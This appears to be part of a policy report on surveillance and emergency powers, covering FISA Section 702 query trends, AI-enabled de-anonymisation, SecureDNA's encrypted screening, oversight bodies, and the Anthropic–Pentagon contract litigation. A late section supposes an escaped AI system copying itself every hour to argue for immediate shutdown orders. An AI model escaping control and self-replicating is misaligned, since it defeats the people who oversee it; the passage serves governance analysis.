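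New approval rules explain only part of the fall. In April 2024, Congress required approval for every search for an American, but more than half of the decline since 2022 had happened by November 2023. Fewer batch searches probably account for much of that earlier decline. If an agent runs 50 search terms together and one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50, so a few large batches can make up most of a year's total. FBI staff ran 51 batches in the spring of 2022 and one in the autumn of 2023. By then the FBI had introduced its own approval rules for batches, and its witnesses said those rules contributed to the decline.

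A change in a default setting had the clearest effect. Until 2021, routine searches of FBI databases automatically included Section 702 data, and many agents searched it by accident. After the FBI reversed the default, searches fell so sharply within three months that the surveillance court found the new setting was "the only apparent explanation". The 90 per cent fall in 2024 is harder to explain, because the new law took effect nearly five months into the counting year. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not measure the effect of each rule. Its witnesses also mentioned fear of punishment, which some agents called "FISA jail", as well as paperwork and repeated audits.

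Agents also follow the rules more closely in the remaining searches. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches from the year after the 2024 law and found 127 violations. The agent lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18 cases, and most of the other violations were typing errors or missing approvals. In 2021, by contrast, about 9 per cent of the reviewed searches failed the legal standard.

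But the totals leave out some searches. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers discovered that an FBI system let agents pick a person from a list of everyone in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The system did not record these as searches, so nobody approved, counted or audited them. The department switched the tool off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper records. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presents this as a technical question that the department has settled. The Brennan Center replies that the FBI went on using a similar tool, so the 2025 total is incomplete too.

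The surveillance court's secret opinion of March 2026 seems to support the critics. According to The American Prospect (2026), which cites the New York Times, the court told the agencies to rebuild their filter tools to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. In October, Laperruque accused the administration of breaking the law by keeping the ruling from the public (*Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, 2026). A filter only narrows the results of an earlier search, so it does not give an agent access to the whole database. But nobody outside the government can say how many uses of filters are missing from the 94 per cent.

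A fall in the total can also hide a shift towards more worrying searches. Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden as saying that "sensitive" searches, including those for journalists and political and religious groups, more than tripled in 2025. Wyden said that the FBI refused to explain why.

The 2024 law also ended the FBI's authority to search the data solely for evidence of ordinary crime, with exceptions such as threats to life and the duty to disclose evidence in court cases. The software blocks a search if the agent selects "evidence of a crime only" as the purpose, but it cannot detect whether the agent has stated the purpose honestly. Searches under the exceptions rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025, but all of them were for court cases, often to find material that might help a defendant. The FBI reports that in three years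 it opened no ordinary criminal investigation of an American on the basis of Section 702 data.

Congress also loosened the limit by widening the purpose itself. The same 2024 law added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the court rejected the government's first plan for using this power, and in April it approved a revised one. There are good reasons to pursue fentanyl smugglers, but Congress justified this system largely by the threat of terrorism, and officials can now also use it against drug trafficking without breaking any rule.

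### When a machine can read everything

Stored data used to be fairly safe from reuse because reading it took so many people. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, roughly one agent for every 67 files.

Suppose an agency has stored 100,000 words of messages from each of a million people. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year can read 30 million words, so reading all the messages once would take about 3,300 analysts a full year. A language model that costs $1 per million tokens (word fragments) could process them for roughly $130,000. The price is an assumption, but a mid-sized police force could afford even ten times as much. Asking a new question, such as who sympathises with a protest movement, would cost the same again.

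Language models also make it easier to link records. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, explains that older software joined databases by looking for a shared name or number. A language model can recognise a person from what they write and how they write. Researchers have used such models to match anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and to identify some participants in interviews stripped of identifying details. Removing names before storage is therefore a weaker safeguard than it was. The models also produce very confident-sounding mistakes, and an official who fears missing a threat has little reason to question a flag.

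Patel (2026) argues in a companion article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, that such models erode the rules that protect Americans whose information appears in foreign intelligence data. The rules on FBI searches, for example, apply when an agent types in a term linked to an American. They might not cover an analyst who asks a model to summarise everything about a planned demonstration, even though the answer may describe Americans whose names nobody typed. A warrant requirement for searches, the reform that critics most often propose, could miss this too. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* notes that such a requirement mainly addresses concerns more than a decade old, while agencies have probably used AI tools on Section 702 data for several years. Feldman (2026) reports in *The Collection Fallacy* that analysts increasingly use language models on raw intelligence.

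Cameras can gain new uses through a software update. Flock, an American company, sells police forces cameras that read number plates. In *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance*, Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026) imagine a woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago. A camera reads the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper sticker and automatically sends an alert. This hypothetical case illustrates a weakness of purpose limits, because a town that approved cameras to find stolen cars may never vote on what else the software is updated to recognise.

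Government agencies can also avoid limits on collection by buying data. The US Supreme Court has held that the government needs a warrant to make a company hand over a person's location history, and in June 2026 it extended this rule to location history covering short periods. Agencies consider purchases exempt from the rule, and the military has bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop federal agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. A purpose limit on AI conversations or DNA orders would need to apply to the companies too, or the government could get around it by buying the data from them.

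AI companies can write purpose limits into their contracts, but a government may not accept them. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude model for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to replace this with "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to bar the company from defence contracts, and Anthropic has sued. Officials said the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but Just Security points out that they do not count purchased data as surveillance.

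The Privacy Act of 1974, the main American statute on data reuse, generally stops federal agencies from disclosing a record about a person without consent. However, an agency can exempt a "routine use" by publishing a notice that the use is compatible with the original purpose. The Act also covers only records that an agency retrieves by a name or other identifier, a definition better suited to paper files than to a model that can find someone from a description. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, proposes wider coverage and independent oversight. Wider coverage would help most if it applied to any search that singles out a person, even without a name or other identifier.

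### Screening that reveals only matches

Legal limits leave the data in place and forbid some uses of it. Technical limits try to ensure that nobody has the data to misuse. SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a Swiss foundation, does this for orders of synthetic DNA. Its system checks an order roughly as follows:

1. The supplier's computer cuts the ordered sequence into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a number, *h*, by a public formula.
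2. It disguises the number with a random secret, *r*, and sends *h*<sup>*r*</sup> to several key servers.
3. The key servers jointly hold another secret, *k*, of which each has only a share. They send back *h*<sup>*rk*</sup>. Because they do not know *r*, they cannot work out *h*.
4. The supplier's computer removes *r*, which leaves *h*<sup>*k*</sup>.
5. It sends *h*<sup>*k*</sup> to a database of dangerous sequences, all encoded with the same *k*. The database returns any matches.

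The calculation raises numbers to a secret power, which is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The screening service therefore learns about matches but cannot read a harmless order, which may be a company's trade secret. The supplier cannot read the list of dangerous sequences either, which would be useful to an attacker.

These guarantees depend on the key servers staying independent. If a government compelled enough of their operators to cooperate with the database, it could encode every published gene with *k* and compare the results with stored queries. A German case shows how easily keyholders may agree to cooperate. Luca, a check-in app for restaurants, encrypted visitors' details so that unlocking them required both the venue and the health office. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating a death after a fall outside a restaurant. The health office pretended there had been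 an infection, the restaurant released its data, and the police contacted 21 possible witnesses. German law forbade this, and prosecutors later admitted it had no legal basis. Germany's other main app, which matched contacts on people's own phones, had no central list of visitors to unlock.

The cryptography also does not hide orders from the supplier, which must know the sequence to make it. Under the American rule, suppliers keep records for eight years, so a government interested in a scientist's past orders could bypass the screening service and demand the supplier's files.

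The easiest way for a later government to use the system for another purpose would be to change the list of things it searches for. The government might add a gene that a favoured company has patented, or sequences used in a field of research it dislikes. The mathematics works equally well for any list, and because the list is secret, suppliers would notice only that the system was rejecting more orders. The foundation or a regulator could reduce this risk by requiring several independent bodies, preferably in different countries, to approve each addition, and by publishing how many entries the list has in each category.

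### Checks on the device, totals and deletion

In August 2021, Apple proposed a similar safeguard for a list of known child abuse images. iPhones would have compared photographs with the list before uploading them to Apple's cloud storage, and Apple could have viewed the matching pictures only after about 30 matches. The list would have contained only images supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. Critics objected that governments would demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Apple said it would refuse, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022.

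An on-device check for questions about biological weapons would keep harmless conversations on the phone or laptop. But it would have to classify conversations by meaning instead of matching known files, so it would make more mistakes, and an update could quietly change what it searches for. Attackers could also remove the check from a computer they control, while most innocent people would keep it.

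With aggregate reporting, an agency receives only totals, such as the number of dangerous questions an AI company refused in a month. Totals can still expose someone. If a university reports eleven flagged users one week and ten the next, and only one user has left, anyone who knows who left can guess that person's status. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the totals. It guarantees that including or removing any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. If *ε* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the published figure reveals almost nothing about any one person and cannot identify a lone attacker. Aggregate reporting therefore suits wastewater testing and measuring trends in misuse. A later government could weaken the protection by raising *ε* or demanding the underlying records.

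Short retention is the simplest technical limit. An agency that deletes records after 30 days never has more than 30 days of them to misuse, about a hundredth of what eight years of storage would hold. A new government can lengthen the period, but that won't recover records already deleted. Deletion must also cover backups, classifier scores and summaries written by language models, since a two-line summary of a deleted conversation may contain everything an official wants. Short retention also makes investigations harder, because investigators might need to reconstruct a weapons project that took a year.

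| Limit | Easiest way to weaken it | What happens to older data |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit in a statute | Amend the law or widen the purpose | Everything in storage becomes available |
| Encrypted matching | Add to the list, or compel the keyholders | Suppliers' own records remain exposed |
| On-device check | Change the list or software by an update | Files still on the device become searchable |
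| Aggregate reporting | Ask for smaller groups or raw records | Exposed only if somebody kept the raw records |
| Short retention | Lengthen the period | Deleted data stays out of reach |

### Warnings that nobody connects

Strict limits can also lead to deaths. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member who had entered the United States. A criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search, but colleagues told him he could not because of rules separating intelligence from criminal cases. Al-Mihdhar helped hijack an airliner on 11 September. The official commission on the attacks later found that the officials had misunderstood the rules and that the investigator could have taken part. The rules did harm because they were so complicated that cautious people applied them too broadly.

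Something similar may be happening with Section 702. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that agents might be failing to run searches they should run, and that approval for sensitive ones could take weeks or months. None of the agents who run searches admitted to being reluctant, though they had heard of colleagues who were. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that PCLOB's staff had the same worry. Klein (2026) argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the 2024 reforms are working and that Congress should not add a court-order requirement. The good compliance figures support him, but they cover only searches that the FBI recorded. Urgent cases are a weaker argument against approval rules, since the law already lets agents search without prior approval to avert a threat to life.

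For pandemic weapons, the case for linking data is quite strong. In the earlier example of a billion AI users, a flag from an AI company raised the odds that someone was a plotter to only about one in 1,100. If an equally accurate and independent check also flagged that person's DNA order, the odds would increase another 9,000-fold, to about eight to one in favour. A rule that kept the AI company and the DNA supplier from ever comparing flags would exclude the best evidence available. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a virologist with a legitimate project might well trigger both flags.

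The companies could make this comparison without pooling all their records. A method called private set intersection, related to the one SecureDNA uses, lets two organisations find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. An AI company and a DNA supplier could compare only the customers each had already flagged, and pass a shared name to investigators only with a judge's approval. The police would then learn about a few people and receive nobody else's conversations or orders. A rule would still have to limit which lists the companies may compare, because the same method could also match AI users against the members of a political party.

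## Oversight by courts, legislatures and independent bodies

A rule on how officials may use data has little effect unless someone outside the agency can discover a breach and stop it. Courts, legislatures and independent bodies share this work, but they differ greatly in their ability to discover breaches and stop them.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Whatever the parties bring, once somebody sues | A measure, or one person's treatment; very rarely a whole emergency |
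| Legislatures | Public reports, and secret briefings for some members | Any power, if enough members vote to end it |
| The secret US surveillance court | The government's applications and its reports of breaches | Surveillance that needs the court's approval |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The agencies' classified files | Nothing; it advises and publishes |
| Treaty bodies | Notices and reports from states, and complaints | Nothing directly; they can find a violation |

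### Courts in wartime

In 1940 Britain's home secretary, Sir John Anderson, detained Robert Liversidge under a wartime regulation that let him detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile origins or associations. Liversidge sued and asked for the reasons. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords ruled by four to one that Anderson did not have to give them, because it was enough that he honestly believed he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented and accused the majority of being "more executive minded than the executive". Nearly forty years later, Lord Diplock said in the same court that the majority had been wrong, though perhaps excusably so at the time.

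In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who stayed at home after the Army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave the area. The majority accepted the Army's judgement that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Before the hearing, Justice Department lawyers had learned that the FBI and the communications regulator had found no support for the Army's claims of secret signals to Japanese ships. The government's brief omitted this. A judge overturned the conviction in 1983, after researchers found documents revealing the omission.

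Judges defer to officials in emergency cases partly because officials know more about the danger. In *Korematsu*, officials did know more, but their information would have helped Korematsu's case.

People rarely know when they are under secret surveillance, which also makes it hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages. An American court may therefore never rule on whether a secret programme is lawful unless a prosecutor discloses it or a company that received an order objects. The European Court, by contrast, did not require the applicants in *Klass* to show that they had been watched.

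### Israel's phone tracking in court

Israel's Supreme Court intervened twice during the emergency against the Shin Bet's tracking of COVID-19 patients. The government had relied on a clause that let it, with a parliamentary committee's approval, give the security service new tasks to protect essential national security interests. On 26 April 2020, the court held in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) that this clause was not enough to authorize the tracking. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the government had to base the tracking on legislation, and the judges also required, by two to one, a special procedure for journalists who caught the virus.

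In *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance* (2020), the law professor Elena Chachko called the decision remarkable because the court was willing to end what the government presented as a key safety programme during a global crisis. In practice, the ruling moved the decision to parliament. The tracking stopped in June, and in July parliament passed a law that allowed it where investigators could not otherwise trace contacts. AFP reported that parliament approved the measure for three weeks, then extended it repeatedly.

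The second ruling, on 1 March 2021, changed more. Six of seven judges held that the government could no longer give the Shin Bet unlimited authority to collect location data, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. The court feared that a temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent, Lincoln Daily News (2021) reported. From 14 March, the Shin Bet could track contacts only if a patient refused to answer investigators' questions or could not answer them well enough.

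The judges still ruled narrowly. They left the law in place and told the government to write clear criteria for using it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). The Jerusalem Post reported that they also declined to rule on the long-term legality of the tracking, because the crisis called for judicial restraint. Parliament then ended the programme, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. When the government revived the tracking for the Omicron variant that November, the court let it continue, and ministers dropped it within days.

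Israel's Supreme Court probably has the best record of any court on mass monitoring in an emergency, and the conditions were favourable. The tracking programme was public, people received messages telling them to isolate, and the state auditor had published figures on how often the tracking was wrong. Even so, the court did not narrow the programme until almost a year after it began, when about half of Israelis had already had a dose of vaccine.

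### Why judges start with the measure

The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some discretion, which it calls a margin of appreciation, to decide whether an emergency exists and what it requires. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), it reasoned that governments are better placed than international judges to make these decisions because they are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". The margin is wide but not unlimited, and the Court has used its own judgement mainly on what an emergency requires. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), for example, it accepted that Kurdish separatist violence had created an emergency in south-eastern Turkey, but found that this did not justify the police holding a suspect for at least fourteen days without bringing him before a judge.

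When the US Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs, it did not decide whether the emergency declaration behind them was valid, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026).

Courts have sensible reasons to review individual emergency measures more closely than the government's claim that an emergency exists. Deciding whether an attack is coming requires a forecast based on intelligence, whereas judges regularly decide whether a rule restricts more people than it needs to. A ruling that no emergency exists would also cancel every measure that depends on one, including some that may be saving lives, while a ruling against one measure leaves the others in place and lets the government try a milder version.

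People disagree about how large and how near the danger of an AI catastrophe is, and the later steps of the proportionality test weigh monitoring against that danger. A court that follows the habit of accepting the government's estimate without checking it has therefore decided much of the case in the government's favour before it examines the monitoring.

### What studies of the rulings found

Courts appear to defer less than the wartime cases imply. In a 2009 study of American appeals court decisions on national security after September 2001, Cass Sunstein found that judges ruled against the government in about 15 per cent of cases. He called the rate low, but too high for a general rule of deference. The right rate is hard to determine because lawyers choose which cases to bring and governments sometimes withdraw a weak measure before a court can rule.

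In a 2005 study of about six decades of civil liberties cases in the US Supreme Court, Lee Epstein and colleagues found that the Court became less favourable to people claiming rights during wartime, but only in cases unrelated to the war. This fits Gross's warning that emergency habits spread into ordinary law. However, the study covered only cases the justices chose to hear, and a court that wants to avoid a confrontation can decline the hardest ones.

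*The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg's survey of more than a hundred countries during the pandemic, found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often restrained national leaders. Some courts insisted on the correct procedure, as Israel's did in 2020, others struck down measures as disproportionate, and a few ordered governments to do more to protect people. That is encouraging, but lockdowns affected millions of people who knew they were affected and could sue. In a less encouraging example, the International Law Association's committee notes that nobody referred France's 2020 law on the health emergency to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, and that the council ruled on constitutional questions about it only months later.

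### Consensus in place of proportionality

Chachko and her fellow law professor Katerina Linos think the usual test fits some modern emergencies badly. It asks whether a measure is proportionate to the aim of returning to normal, but governments also use crises to make lasting changes, which no such test could approve. Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, defend a different test that courts in stable democracies could apply to such "transformative" measures:

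1. There must be broad agreement across parties, ideologies and institutions.
2. The measure must not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, even indirectly.
3. It must have a time limit, as under the existing rules.

Of the paper's three American examples, only President Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes the test, because the sitting president, the president-elect and the leaders of both parties supported it. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt both fail.

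Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian campaign group, object that "consensus" is arbitrary and amorphous, and that fear can produce an artificial consensus. Chachko and Linos reply that the rule on vulnerable groups guards against this, that the time limit prevents a frightened majority from making its choice permanent, and that ordinary constitutional protections still apply.

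The reply works better for a car industry rescue than for surveillance. Surveillance laws can win broad consensus in a crisis, as the Patriot Act did when it passed the Senate almost unanimously while the country was still in shock. A recording device worn by everyone would also pass a simple test of equal treatment. The rule on indirect burdens might prohibit it if the software flagged immigrants or foreign-born scientists more often than others. But if it intruded equally on everybody, it could satisfy both new requirements. Chachko and Linos offer them as a substitute for proportionality, the part of present law that the device would most clearly fail. Courts would do better to add the consensus requirement to the existing test.

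### Votes to end an emergency

Congress meant to keep control of emergencies when it passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. The original Act let a simple majority in both chambers end an emergency without the president's approval. The Supreme Court removed this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case that did not concern emergency powers. The House of Representatives had voted on its own to overrule the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

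The ruling invalidated "legislative vetoes" of this kind throughout federal law. In 1985 Congress rewrote the Act so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can sustain the veto and keep the emergency in force. In 2019 the House voted by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build the border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto.

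The ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse the current default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it, so either chamber could end one by not acting. This is compatible with *Chadha* because Congress would pass a law to continue the power rather than cancel it by a vote of its own. House and Senate committees backed the bill in December 2024 with only one vote against. Americans for Prosperity Foundation reported that, as of May 2026, nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress.

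Requiring legislative approval after thirty days would stop a president from governing for years on an old declaration, but legislators would vote while fear was still high. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman addressed this with a rising voting threshold. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a more modest version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60 per cent.

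Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority for each renewal of emergency powers after a terrorist attack, but the Senate's votes on Section 702 show how this rule might affect surveillance. If the first renewal had needed 60 per cent of those voting and the second 70 per cent, the 2012 vote of 73 to 23 would have passed easily. The 2018 vote of 65 to 34, about 66 per cent, would have failed, and the programme would have ended that year. Some senators might have voted differently if they had known that their votes would decide the outcome.

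The drawback is that a fifth of the members could eventually end a power the country still needed. This matters especially for AI, because rising majorities are designed for a danger that fades, while the risk of a pandemic weapon may grow. The scheme suits extra powers taken after a particular incident, such as the theft of a pathogen, but it would be a poor way to govern DNA screening, which a legislature can keep as ordinary law by simple majority.

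### The secret court and the watchdog

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can see and stop more than most overseers. Its judges hold security clearances and rule before surveillance begins, usually after hearing only from the government. They refused 11 of almost 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012, but in 2013 the presiding judge reported that about a quarter of the applications over three months had changed substantially in response to the court's questions. Critics who call the court a rubber stamp are therefore not quite fair. Like any court that hears one side, though, it depends on that side's honesty. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court had approved, contained 17 significant errors or omissions.

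Since 2015, Congress has required the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to consider appointing an outside lawyer in cases that raise new legal questions. This helps more with legal arguments than with facts, because the lawyer cannot interview the suspect or find missing evidence.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose reviews found almost no value in bulk phone records, can check an agency's claims against its files but cannot order the agency to stop anything. Its influence comes from publishing its findings, so its independence matters. The Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). By May 2025 the FBI's director had also closed an office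 that looked for misuse of surveillance inside the bureau.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The appeal was then on hold for a Supreme Court case on the president's power to dismiss another agency's members (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In mid-November 2026, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to side with LeBlanc and Felten.

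The Board is still publishing. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a staff report that concludes the FBI's method of ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity". The page names only one member, Williams, who also published an article urging Congress to renew Section 702. She may well be right about the programme, but the same advice would have been far more persuasive from a board with members from both parties.

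Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, most surveillance warrants need approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who can refuse it. The commissioner's office also inspects the agencies afterwards.

Treaty bodies have the weakest position. When a state gives notice of a derogation, nobody has to approve it, and the UN Human Rights Committee might not question the government until the state's next periodic report, which can be years later. The notice mainly alerts outsiders, and a state does not have to give one for monitoring under an ordinary statute.

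### Judging secret tests

A government that wanted to shut down an AI model, or monitor its users, might rely on a test of the model that it could not publish. Questions that test a model's ability to help with biological weapons are themselves dangerous, and the results may reveal how to get past the model's safeguards. As in *Korematsu*, a judge would then have to decide a case in which only the government had the facts.

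Since 1997, British courts have used special advocates to handle secret evidence. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the evidence and argue against the government on behalf of the person affected. They generally cannot discuss the evidence with the person they represent, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only that person could give.

A test of a model has an advantage over an intelligence report, because someone else can repeat it. A judge could appoint an independent evaluator to put the same questions to the same model and report in private whether the results hold. Judges in 1944 had no such way to check a report of signals at sea. The evaluator would need access to the exact version of the model, which the company controls. The results may also depend on the tester, since a skilled one may get dangerous answers that a hurried one does not. Repeating the test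 would not show whether any user intends an attack, so judges would still have to weigh informants and intercepted messages to assess that part of the claim.

### When a company refuses

AI companies hold the models and the users' conversations, so a government that wants either usually has to get it from them. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether a company's refusal can limit surveillance.

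The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out mostly undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses", the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions.

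Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth then applied the label under two laws, and the company challenged each action in a different court.

The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and blocked the wider bans as well. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down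 during a military operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

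However the case ends, the refusal did not leave the department without a model. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, the day after the deadline. Judge Lin's ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through moving to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a Pentagon official insisted after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

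The refusal did make the terms public. OpenAI's contract also allowed "all lawful purposes", and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the law would still allow mass surveillance with purchased data. On 2 March OpenAI added wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company also excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a separate agreement. The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

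A contractual promise also gives little protection if the company cannot see what its customer does. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and no direct view of how the department used Claude. OpenAI says it runs its models in its own cloud, with its own classifiers and staff with security clearances, which should make a breach easier to notice. But a department could avoid this supervision by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

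Earlier refusals had similarly limited results. After September 2001 the telephone company Qwest reportedly declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, but larger rivals cooperated and the programme went ahead. In 2007 Yahoo challenged a surveillance order before the secret court. It lost, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. But a company that has received an order can prove that the order exists, so Yahoo obtained a ruling on the merits, which the plaintiffs in *Clapper* never did.

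Companies are therefore more useful for challenging the government in court than for protecting the public from surveillance themselves. Nobody elected them, and a company that can refuse to assist mass surveillance can also refuse a reasonable request or grant an outrageous one. The digital rights group EFF (2026) supported Anthropic in court but objected that how much surveillance Americans face should not depend on closed negotiations between the military and an AI company. It wants Congress to set the limits in law, which would also bind OpenAI and every other supplier.

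### Order first, review after

Some orders cannot wait for a hearing. If an escaped AI system doubled its copies every hour and never ran short of computers, one copy would become almost 17 million within a day. If a judge took two days to decide whether to allow a shutdown, the application would describe a much smaller problem than the one that then existed. For this reason, most of the proposals for emergency halting orders let an official act at once.

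Prompt review afterwards can largely make up for the lack of a prior hearing. In urgent cases in Britain, the authorities can begin surveillance without a judicial commissioner's approval, but a commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve the warrant. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. A shutdown order could likewise lapse unless a judge confirmed it within a few days.

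The Anthropic litigation shows how badly review works without such a deadline. Judge Lin issued a temporary injunction fairly early, but her final ruling came six months after the first orders, and the appeals court in Washington took almost seven months to rule. In April, that court had refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, because it thought a company's financial losses mattered less than the military's choice of technology during a war. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars.

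Judges also need to test the claim of urgency. Lin found no urgency that justified acting before the company could respond, partly because the department kept negotiating after announcing the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here". The majority in Washington accepted that the second law's urgent procedure was lawful. An official's conduct is often the best evidence available, as it was in the *Greek Case*, and a court can examine it without knowing anything about AI.

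Court review can more safely wait until after an emergency order takes effect if a court could undo the harm. A company can switch a model back on after a wrongful shutdown and claim compensation, although a hospital or power company that relied on the model might suffer in the meantime. Once an official has read someone's private messages, a court cannot undo that, so orders to hand over messages should need a judge's approval first, except where life is in immediate danger.

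American law already lets investigators save time without bypassing a judge. They can tell an internet company to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek the court order they need to read them. The same procedure would suit a flagged conversation about pathogens. The company would save a copy within minutes, so the suspect could not destroy the evidence, and no official would see it until a judge had agreed.
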